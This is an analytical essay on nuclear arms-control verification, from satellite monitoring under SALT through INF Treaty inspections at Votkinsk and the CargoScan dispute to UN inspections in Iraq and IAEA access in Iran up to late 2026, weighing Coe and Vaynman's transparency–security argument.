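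Soviet encryption increased after 1979, and the Reagan administration called it a violation. The Soviets replied that the Americans should say which data they were missing. The Americans refused because the answer would have shown what their antennas could pick up and what they could decode. Officials discussing the freeze in 1964 had also feared exposing sources. The transparency–security trade-off normally concerns the secrets of the watched state, but here the monitoring state also had secrets to protect. The two countries resolved the problem only in START, which required them to hand over most of the data.

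Encryption made other disputes harder to settle, including one over new missiles. SALT II let each country introduce one new type of light intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union named the SS-24. It then tested another, the SS-25, and described it as a modernised version of the old SS-13. Whether the treaty allowed this depended partly on whether the two missiles differed by more than 5% in size, weight or payload. The United States decided they did and declared a violation, but the Soviet Union never agreed.

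Missile stocks were a smaller worry. Because SALT I limited launchers and not missiles, either side could legally build spare missiles and store them, and nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how many it had. Some Soviet missiles left the silo before their engines lit, which damaged the silo less and might have let crews reload it. SALT II therefore banned rapid-reload equipment and prohibited storing extra missiles at launch sites, but it set no limit on stocks elsewhere. This gap was tolerable while each side had more than a thousand missiles ready to fire, because a spare missile without a launcher is of little use in the first hours of a nuclear war.

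### Did satellites make SALT I possible?

Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes of 1964 and 1972 to better satellite monitoring. In their appendix, they go further and attribute the change to the launch of American spy satellites. That cannot be right as it stands, because Corona had been returning photographs for more than three years when Johnson proposed the freeze. They also put fifteen years between the two negotiations instead of eight, because they date SALT I to 1979.

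| | 1964 freeze | 1972 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Main limits | Missiles, bombers and missile defences | Missile launchers, interceptors and radars |
| Monitoring | Inspections | National technical means |
| Smallest detail visible to American satellites that searched wide areas | About 3 metres | Under 1 metre |
| Soviet position on photographic satellites | Had just dropped its demand for a ban | Promised not to interfere with them |
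| American and Soviet land-based intercontinental missiles | More than 800 and about 200 | 1,054 and about 1,600, including launchers under construction |

Washington could probably have monitored a freeze on missile silos in 1964, if it had proposed one, because satellite photographs with three-metre detail were already enough to find a missile base under construction. It would have had somewhat less confidence than it did later, when the satellites were much better and American officials had more reason to trust the pictures after a decade of checking them against other evidence. The first Corona satellite worked for about a day, while Hexagon, which first flew in 1971, could photograph enormous areas for weeks. In 1967 Johnson told a private audience in Nashville that space photography had revealed how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and that earlier guesses had been far too high.

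The change in what SALT limited is the best evidence for Coe and Vaynman's argument. The United States had wanted to limit missiles but settled for limiting launchers, a real concession because it left missile stocks and warheads unrestricted. It is hard to explain this except as a way to fit the limits to what satellites could detect.

Their account explains less well why the Soviet Union agreed. Moscow had less need of satellites to find American silos, because the United States published a great deal about its own forces. The biggest change for Moscow was in the strategic balance. According to the Office of the Historian, Johnson pressed the Kremlin for an agreement on strategic weapons during his last two years in office. The talks did not open until late 1969, when the Soviet Union had almost caught up in land-based missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 caused part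 of the delay, but the delay also suited a government that did not want to freeze its forces while they were behind.

Missile defence gave both sides another reason to bargain. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, the American military chiefs argued before the talks began that a decision to deploy defences would press Moscow to negotiate. By 1972 the United States was building such a system, and the ABM Treaty stopped it from expanding.

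The model can account for the change in the balance. The Soviet Union had less to gain from extra silos in 1972 than in 1964, so it was less tempted to cheat. On this reading, monitoring improved while the amount needed fell, so comparing 1964 with 1972 cannot show which change mattered more. Satellites were probably necessary for SALT I, because Washington would otherwise have insisted on inspections, but they were not enough, since they would not have persuaded Moscow to accept a four-to-one disadvantage.

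The failure to ban MIRVs shows the same thing. In 1970 the United States, which was ahead in the technology, proposed to ban testing and deployment but insisted on inspections. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested MIRVs successfully, proposed to ban production and deployment without inspections but to allow tests. Each side's proposal protected its own position. Neither government pursued a ban on tests alone, which would have been fairly easy to monitor from outside, at least until the Soviet Union had a reliable design. When they exchanged figures in June 1979, the United States had 1,046 launchers for missiles with MIRVs and the Soviet Union had 752.

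## The INF Treaty: inspectors at the factory gate

SALT I left out mobile missile launchers, which satellites could not count reliably. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Most of these missiles travelled on mobile launchers. To check the ban, American inspectors spent 13 years living beside a missile factory near the Urals, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched one in Utah.

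### Why satellites were not enough

The most important Soviet missile of this class was the SS-20, which carried three warheads and could hit western Europe from Soviet territory. The Soviet Union began deploying it in the late 1970s, and in 1983 the United States responded by starting to deploy Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe. The SS-20 travelled on a large truck. Kenneth Adelman, head of the American arms control agency, said in a 1987 speech cited by Coe and Vaynman that mobile launchers could move often and at night, and were far easier to hide than silos.

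Missiles in storage were even harder to count. A three-year study by the House Intelligence Committee found that American surveillance could not reliably monitor the large stocks of undeployed missiles the treaty would cover, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*.

The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20 missiles. The CIA and the State Department had estimated 550 to 600, and the Defense Intelligence Agency 1,000 to 1,200, according to a newspaper report filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, used the higher estimates to accuse Moscow of hiding up to 300 missiles. No one ever found such a force, but satellites could not have ruled it out at the time.

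### "Anytime, anywhere"

The United States responded by demanding inspections "anytime, anywhere", with almost unrestricted access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union had refused such inspections for decades, but Gorbachev changed course. The National Security Archive (2019), which has published records from both governments, recounts that Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting their March 1987 proposal. In April, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more thorough inspection regime than Washington was ready for. A senior Soviet negotiator pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors only at factory gates, while the Soviets would let them inside.

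American officials now had to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors in their own factories. Some nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it might have let the Soviet Union inspect a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States had sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe to accept itself, confident that Moscow would refuse.

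The officials worried about secrets unrelated to the treaty, such as stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* gives the example of Air Force Plant 19 in San Diego, where only a few buildings made launchers for the banned cruise missiles but inspectors could have entered any building there. It also repeats a defector's story that Soviet visitors to American aircraft plants wore shoes with sticky soles to pick up metal filings, which would reveal the alloys the plants used.

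In August 1987 the United States presented a narrower verification plan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reports two explanations. The State Department said that a complete ban needed less inspection than the earlier idea of letting each side keep 100 warheads. Other officials said the change removed provisions that Moscow could have used for spying. Both explanations are plausible. A single missile seen anywhere would prove a violation of a ban, while a limit of 100 warheads would require inspectors to count them all. However, the CIA wanted no inspections, which the ban does not explain.

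The final treaty gave inspectors no right to search undeclared sites. Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, acknowledged a week after the signing that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere. He said that only a right to inspect anywhere, without refusal, would offer hope of preventing that, and that it was not in America's interest to give Soviet inspectors the same right. He argued that hidden missiles would soon lose their military value, because the Soviet Union could not test them, train crews or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. The treaty therefore relied on closed monitoring for places that inspectors could not visit.

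### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

Soviet officials had long believed that the Americans would use inspections to study the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons. In the mid-1980s, several Soviet agencies concluded that these fears were exaggerated, according to memoirs and Politburo records cited by Coe and Vaynman. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, which dealt with inspections of conventional forces, a Soviet negotiator argued that the Soviet Union would also learn a great deal about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, but the political leaders outvoted him.

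Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the resistance to inspections was "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman take him to mean weaknesses that would embarrass Soviet commanders rather than help an enemy. Inspections might even help Gorbachev control his own military. But the two kinds of weakness overlap, since a disorganised division is both embarrassing and easier to defeat. It is safer to conclude that the leadership accepted some military exposure in return for a treaty it wanted.

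Gorbachev had several reasons to want a treaty. Pershing IIs could reach Soviet targets within minutes, which was largely why the Soviet military supported the treaty, although many officers disliked giving up the shorter-range missiles. Gorbachev also had little time. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev warned that Moscow needed a major new initiative to get any arms agreement before Reagan left office. The next day the Politburo agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from long-range missiles and missile defence.

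Coe and Vaynman attribute the deal to a milder trade-off between transparency and security. They place the "anytime, anywhere" proposal in the first round of talks, which ended in 1983, and the narrower proposals in the second. But the National Security Archive dates the "anytime, anywhere" proposal to 1987, and the first round ended because the Soviet delegation walked out when American missiles began arriving in Europe. So the contrast between the two rounds is weak evidence for their theory. In August 1987 the United States gave up access that the Soviet Union had just offered, at least partly to protect its own secrets, which is much better evidence.

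### What the treaty required

Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, with the dimensions and weight of each missile type. The lists covered 133 sites in the Soviet Union and allied countries and 31 in the United States and western Europe. Inspectors then had 90 days to visit the sites and check the lists against what they found.

The treaty provided for five kinds of inspection. *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), by the On-Site Inspection Agency, the American body that carried them out, gives the numbers for the first six years.

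| Inspection | Purpose | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared numbers at the start | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | Watch the other side destroy its missiles and launchers | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | Confirm that banned activity at a site had ended | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | Check that no missiles had returned to a listed site | 105 | 105 |
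| Continuous monitoring | Watch what left a factory | One plant, day and night | One plant, day and night |

Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Both sides used their full quota up to June 1994.

Several other countries also had to consent to inspections, because many of the missiles were on their territory. Soviet inspectors visited American bases in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, and American inspectors visited Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The chapter *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union remained legally responsible for the treaty, since they were its only parties.

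### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The August plan no longer called for inspectors at factory gates, on the assumption that the factories would have to stop making missiles. But the factory at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, could continue making them. It had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty permitted.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 and SS-25 had physically similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. The clearest difference was inside, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25. Inspectors who measured and weighed only the canister might therefore have let an SS-20 through. Opening every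 canister would have shown them far more of the SS-25 than the Soviet Union wanted them to see.

Under the treaty, up to 30 Americans could stay outside the factory to watch its gate, patrol its fence and check every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not go in. They could also choose eight canisters a year at random and have the Soviets open them for a visual check.

Eight openings a year were more likely to catch large-scale cheating than a single hidden missile. Suppose that 80 canisters left the factory in a year. If one contained an SS-20, the inspectors would have a 10% chance of opening it. If ten did, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67%. The United States wanted to check every missile, so it needed an instrument that could measure the second stage through the canister.

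Critics complained that the Soviet Union could aim SS-25s at the targets of its old SS-20s. This was a fair criticism of what the treaty achieved, but the legal alternative also made monitoring easier, because it gave the Soviet government less reason to risk smuggling SS-20s through the gate.

The United States had no permitted missile that resembled a banned one in the same way, so it was mainly to reciprocate that it opened a factory at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, to Soviet inspectors. They watched the 400 to 500 vehicles that came and went each week. If a departing vehicle was large enough to hold a Pershing II first stage, they checked its cargo with a tape measure and a measuring rod.

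Both governments limited what the inspectors could see in their spare time. A nurse who joined the American team at Votkinsk in 1991 described 30 people living on about two and a half acres. They had to ask a day in advance to go out, were often refused, and always had an escort. Soviet inspectors in Utah spoke at local clubs and attended sports events, but American escorts took them there, and they were not allowed to visit private homes.

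### CargoScan and the dispute of 1990

The Americans used an X-ray machine called CargoScan. A cable pulled the railcar through a special building, where X-rays passed through the canister and produced an image of part of the missile. Inspectors could measure the length and diameter of the second stage from this image, and so learn whether the missile was an SS-20 without seeing the rest of it.

Unlike an information barrier, CargoScan showed the inspectors an image. The Soviet Union therefore had to be sure that the machine recorded only the agreed section and that nobody could later extract more information from the recording.

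This was hard to agree on. The United States had developed the technology, and its experts had to explain it to Soviet negotiators. *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* (Toivanen, 2017) treats the INF Treaty as a case in which such instruments helped the negotiations as well as the monitoring. But the two countries did not sign detailed rules for CargoScan until December 1989, 18 months after the treaty came into force. Until then, the inspectors relied on outside measurements and the eight openings.

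American technicians installed the X-ray equipment in January 1990 and declared it ready. Soviet officials disagreed, and raised concerns about radiation safety, operating procedures and the storage of magnetic tapes. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reports that they mainly wanted the machine to record only as much of the missile as was needed to establish its dimensions.

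On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory, and the American commander asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building in the American compound while their governments discussed what to do. On 9 March Soviet officials said they were taking the railcar away. The Americans protested and asked the Soviet officials to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles then left without being scanned.

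Secretary of State James Baker complained to Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan take the necessary measurements. The machine was in use by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet side later complained that some images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

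The Soviet refusal was probably not an attempt to smuggle out an SS-20. Soviet officials let the Americans open the first canister and examine the other two from outside, and they accepted the scanner once its procedures had changed. That behaviour fits a worry about what the X-rays would record. The dispute also shows the weakness of leaving technical details until after a treaty is in force. The inspectors had a clear right to scan the missiles, but they could not do so until the Soviets agreed that the machine was working as promised.

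### What the inspections achieved

By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846, including 654 SS-20s, and the United States gave up 846, including 234 Pershing IIs. The treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads, and both could keep the nuclear material and guidance systems. Helms objected to this exemption, but it meant that inspectors did not have to examine warheads, whose designs were among the most closely guarded secrets. Negotiators took up warhead counting in later treaties on long-range missiles.

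The United States carried out 540 inspections over 13 years and the other parties 311, according to Ambassador Steven Steiner in the State Department's *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives 851 for the United States and 540 for the other side, apparently because someone mistook the combined total for the American one. A Russian general quoted in Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001) counted 770 American inspections and 440 Russian ones. Steiner's figure for the United States fits the American inspection agency's earlier records, if one leaves out the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk.

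The inspections worked well at declared sites but could reveal little about anywhere else. In March 1990, during the argument over CargoScan, it emerged that East Germany secretly had 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, a type of missile that the treaty banned. Moscow said that it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. If so, the Soviet Union no longer owned them and did not have to declare them, and East Germany was not a party to the treaty. This explanation did not satisfy the American government. The missiles were not at a declared site, so inspectors had never had a reason to go there.

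### The missile that inspectors never saw

The right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001, although the ban was permanent. The negotiators had limited inspections to 13 years, by which time the old missiles and their bases would be long gone. Once inspections ended, each side had to check the INF ban with its own satellites and other intelligence. Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, but now monitored long-range missiles.

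American intelligence then concluded that Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the Obama administration began raising its concerns with Russia in 2013. The United States did not publish the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017. By then, American officials said, Russia had deployed it with several battalions.

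In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had allegedly disguised the range of the 9M729 missile. The treaty allowed a country to test a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test might have looked legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

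Russia replied that the missile's range was below 500 kilometres. In December 2018 it said it would not let the United States inspect one (The Moscow Times, *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile*, 2018). The next month it showed foreign military attachés a canister and launcher and gave the range as 480 kilometres. The United States did not attend, arguing that a display could not prove the missile's range.

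The Americans had a point. At Votkinsk, inspectors could identify an SS-20 because both sides had agreed on its dimensions. The two sides had no agreed description of the 9M729, and a cruise missile's range depends on its fuel, engine and flight path, which inspectors cannot judge by looking at its canister. An inspection with access to the fuel tank and test data might have helped, but it would have revealed much more about a new weapon than CargoScan did about the SS-25.

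Russia also made accusations of its own:

- It said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles, because they were based on a launcher that does so from warships.
- It said that target missiles used in American missile-defence tests were banned intermediate-range missiles under another name.
- It said that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile.

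The United States rejected all three, saying that the Romanian site lacked the equipment to launch cruise missiles, that the treaty permitted the targets, and that drones were a different kind of weapon because they returned to base. The two governments discussed their complaints in November 2016 at the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's joint body, but made no progress.

*The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes part of the deadlock to the lack of any right to inspections after 2001. Extending the old inspections would probably not have been enough, because they covered sites connected with the missiles of the 1980s, and the Americans at Votkinsk were watching a factory for ballistic missiles. A right to demand inspections of suspected new weapons would have been more useful,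 particularly for the launchers in Romania, where inspectors could have looked for the disputed equipment.

If the American account is right, closed monitoring succeeded in detecting that the 9M729 violated the treaty, but it was less successful in proving it. For years the United States gave few details in public, so outsiders had little evidence to judge. NATO governments, which had access to some of the intelligence, formally supported the accusation in December 2018. Their support makes it more credible, but Russia never accepted the evidence.

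The United States announced in February 2019 that it was leaving the treaty. American officials had also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of the banned ranges. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a version of the launcher that Russia had complained about in Romania. The test showed that such a launcher could fire a cruise missile from land, but not that the one in Romania was equipped to do so.

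## Iraq and Iran: inspectors suspected of spying

Iraq accepted inspectors in April 1991 because it had just lost a war, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted them to get the INF Treaty, which both wanted. The United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres, and kept economic sanctions in place to make it comply. The inspectors had the formal right to go almost anywhere. But the US government, which supplied many of them, also wanted to overthrow Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, and Iraq suspected them of spying. Iran later came to suspect inspectors too, after Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that the IAEA had been visiting for years.

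### What outsiders had missed before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept IAEA safeguards, which are checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and inspectors compare the reports with their own measurements, with the help of seals and cameras. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, inspectors checked the reactor fuel about twice a year. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings there, which the inspectors did not enter.

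Satellites did little better, because they could photograph the buildings but analysts didn't know what many of them were for. Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, which use very large magnets to separate out the kind of uranium used in bombs. The United States had abandoned this method after the Second World War, and few analysts expected anyone to revive it. The American target list included two nuclear sites when the Gulf War began, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

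A defector told Western officials about Iraq's calutrons. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from an army base near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. In September another team found papers on bomb design in Baghdad. When the inspectors refused to give the papers back, Iraqi troops kept them in a car park for four days.

The IAEA dismantled Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons. UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and a large biological weapons plant. Security Council members and Saddam both seem to have expected the work to take a few months, according to The New York Review of Books, but it went on for more than seven years. The Arms Control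 Association, an American group that supports arms control agreements, judged that the two bodies had removed most of Iraq's banned capabilities even without its full cooperation.

However, Iraq had also destroyed many undeclared weapons in secret in 1991 and kept poor records. This later made it very hard for Iraq to prove that the weapons were gone, because inspectors could not count missiles that Iraq had blown up years earlier.

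### The defection of 1995

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan after a family dispute. Inspectors had already traced Iraqi imports of far more bacterial growth medium than hospitals could use, and in July Iraq had admitted making biological agents, though it denied putting them into weapons. Coe and Vaynman therefore give the inspectors too little credit when they write that parts of the nuclear programme and most of the biological one came to light only because of Kamel's defection.

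After the defection, Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also admitted that in 1990 it had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. Iraqi officials then led inspectors to a chicken farm that held more than half a million pages of documents, and blamed Kamel for hiding them.

Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered all the banned weapons destroyed and that nothing was left. The record of that interview stayed secret until 2003. In the meantime, his defection served mainly as evidence that Iraq could fool inspectors for years, and UNSCOM began to investigate Iraq's methods of concealment in addition to searching for what it had hidden.

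### The U-2, the palaces and the security service

From August 1991 the United States lent UNSCOM a U-2. American pilots flew it, UNSCOM chose what to photograph, and Iraq received notice of the flights. The pictures helped inspectors plan their visits and watch for vehicles leaving by the back gate. But the United States also saw the pictures, and Iraq complained that they would help American bombers. In November 1997 Iraq threatened to shoot the aircraft down. UNSCOM also took U-2 film to Israel, where Israeli analysts helped interpret it. This helped the inspections but strongly reinforced Iraq's suspicions.

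UNSCOM's investigation of concealment led it to the Special Security Organization, which hid documents and equipment from inspectors and protected Saddam. Anyone who learned how its men moved files around Baghdad might also learn how they moved the president. Coe and Vaynman note that Saddam's palaces were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work, but inspecting them would also have revealed his security arrangements.

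After several standoffs, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan reached an agreement with Iraq in February 1998 that let inspectors, accompanied by diplomats, into eight presidential compounds. The inspectors found almost nothing, but Iraq had had plenty of time to clear the buildings.

Inspectors also carried radio scanners to record Iraqi guards' messages during visits. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had secretly used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA also reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. UNSCOM had already withdrawn from Iraq in December 1998, hours before American and British forces began bombing. The bombing hit suspected weapons sites, but also buildings of the security service and the guard units that protected the regime.

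### Why Saddam obstructed the inspectors

Before the 2003 war, most American officials assumed that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it still had weapons. Wisconsin Project's *Iraq*, an article from a group that tracks weapons proliferation, described seven years of tricks, "all aimed at protecting" the weapons programmes. This was largely true until 1995, but it explains the later obstruction less well. After the invasion, American investigators established that by 1996 Iraq had no banned stockpiles and had suspended its programmes. They also found that Saddam meant to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

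The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues that Saddam obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s because he feared for his own safety. The United States was supporting Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and he had faced uprisings, coup plots and attempts on his life. Coe and Vaynman, who adopt this argument, point out that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with the regime's security. In audiotapes that American forces captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

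The best-known rival explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had banned weapons. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and its army was much weaker after 1991. *Beware of Dog*, a student journal article based partly on the FBI's interrogations of Saddam, calls deterring Iran a feasible explanation. But it describes Saddam as claiming to have the weapons, whereas his government repeatedly denied having them, including in a 12,000-page declaration to the UN in December 2002.

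Saddam told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. He thought the inspectors would have shown Iran where to do the most damage. Supporters of the deterrence theory cite this interview, but it fits the transparency–security trade-off at least as well, because Saddam could have feared that inspectors would expose a weak army without wanting anyone to believe he had weapons he didn't have.

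The captured records therefore support Koblentz on the disputes over palaces and the security service. They don't rule out a bluff, since Saddam might not have explained one to a room full of officials. Some of his generals believed that other units had chemical weapons until he told them otherwise shortly before the war. But there is better evidence that he worried about his security than that he planned to deceive Iran.

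Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that only the trade-off gave Iraq a reason to turn down very intrusive inspections. This overlooks how little Saddam could expect in return. American officials had said that sanctions would remain while he ruled, a position that MERIP's *Legalism and Realism in the Gulf* (1998) called "legally untenable". If complying would not end the sanctions, he had little reason to open his palaces even to inspectors he trusted. The American wish to remove him made inspections dangerous and compliance less rewarding, and the two effects are hard to separate.

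### What the inspectors knew before the invasion

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, under Security Council Resolution 1441 and the threat of an American invasion. A new UN commission led by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, had replaced UNSCOM. The UN employed its staff directly instead of borrowing them from governments, and Blix insisted that intelligence agencies could give his inspectors information but should not expect any back.

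Iraq let the inspectors into a palace within days but took until February 2003 to agree to U-2 flights. Saddam was still as afraid of spies as before, but the threat of invasion had made refusing access more dangerous than granting it.

In less than four months, Blix's teams made 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew slightly farther than 150 kilometres. Iraq began destroying the missiles under their supervision. The teams found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but they still couldn't account for all the old ones. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that resolving the remaining questions would take months, not years.

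The nuclear findings were firmer. On the same day Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Aluminium tubes that the United States had linked to enrichment were probably for rockets, and documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were forgeries.

These results did not persuade Washington or London. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) complained that neither government acknowledged the inspectors' positive results, and that the United States had long wavered between disarming Iraq and changing its regime. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, had also raised serious doubts about inspections themselves in an article called *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq*. After the invasion he led the Iraq Survey Group, the American investigation that reported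 in 2004 that Iraq had no such stockpiles.

Coe and Vaynman use the Iraq Survey Group as evidence that inspections could be intrusive enough at modest cost. But the group operated in an occupied country, where it could search any building and question captured officials. Its access shows how much would have satisfied the United States, and why no government in power would have granted it.

### What the IAEA could see in Iran

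The IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997 because of what it had missed at Tuwaitha. States can add this agreement to their ordinary safeguards. Under it, a state also reports on mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges for enriching uranium. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to detect microscopic traces of uranium. They can also ask to visit undeclared places to resolve a question. By the end of 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 countries.

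The protocol does not exempt military bases, but inspectors need a reason connected with nuclear activity to visit one. The host can use managed access or try to answer the inspectors' question another way. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006 but never ratified it.

The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon in a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. From 2012 it asked to visit the building, while satellite images showed demolition and the removal of soil around it. Iran allowed a visit only in September 2015, and Iranian staff took the samples themselves under agreed procedures. The samples contained a couple of man-made uranium particles, too few to establish what had happened there.

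Iran made a wider deal in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for sanctions relief, it agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again and to keep at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at a purity of at most 3.67%. Inspectors could watch uranium from the mine onwards and check the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Instruments at the enrichment plant measured purity continuously.

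Under the Iran nuclear deal, disputes over undeclared sites, including military ones, could take up to 24 days to resolve. This delay was a bigger problem for detecting bomb design, which may involve only computers and conventional explosives, than for detecting enrichment, which leaves uranium dust that is hard to remove completely. The deal banned several kinds of design work but gave inspectors no specific procedure for checking that this work had stopped. This fits Coe and Vaynman's comparison of two nuclear bans, in which weapons work was harder to check than enrichment.

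The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol. The IAEA also lost access to the centrifuge workshops and has not known since then how many centrifuges Iran has.

### After the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over nuclear material at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that morning, and the IAEA cancelled the visit. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

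Iran then had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) notes that inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. About 265 kilograms of the stock was uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The IAEA estimates that one bomb might take 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the stock was enough for about ten, after further enrichment. The agency aims to check such material often enough to detect a diversion within a month, but by November 2026 it had not checked this stock for 17 months.

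The inspectors left Iran in June 2025 for their own safety, and access since then has depended heavily on the site:

- In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, but inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August.
- In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board demanded a full account of its uranium.
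- By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant in the early stages of construction. They had visited none of the damaged ones.
- On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped. The IAEA visited Bushehr in early June, and during a ceasefire its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that wider inspections would follow, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. They did not.
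- In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month, but nowhere else.

In November 2026 Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and argued that no technical obstacle prevented inspections.

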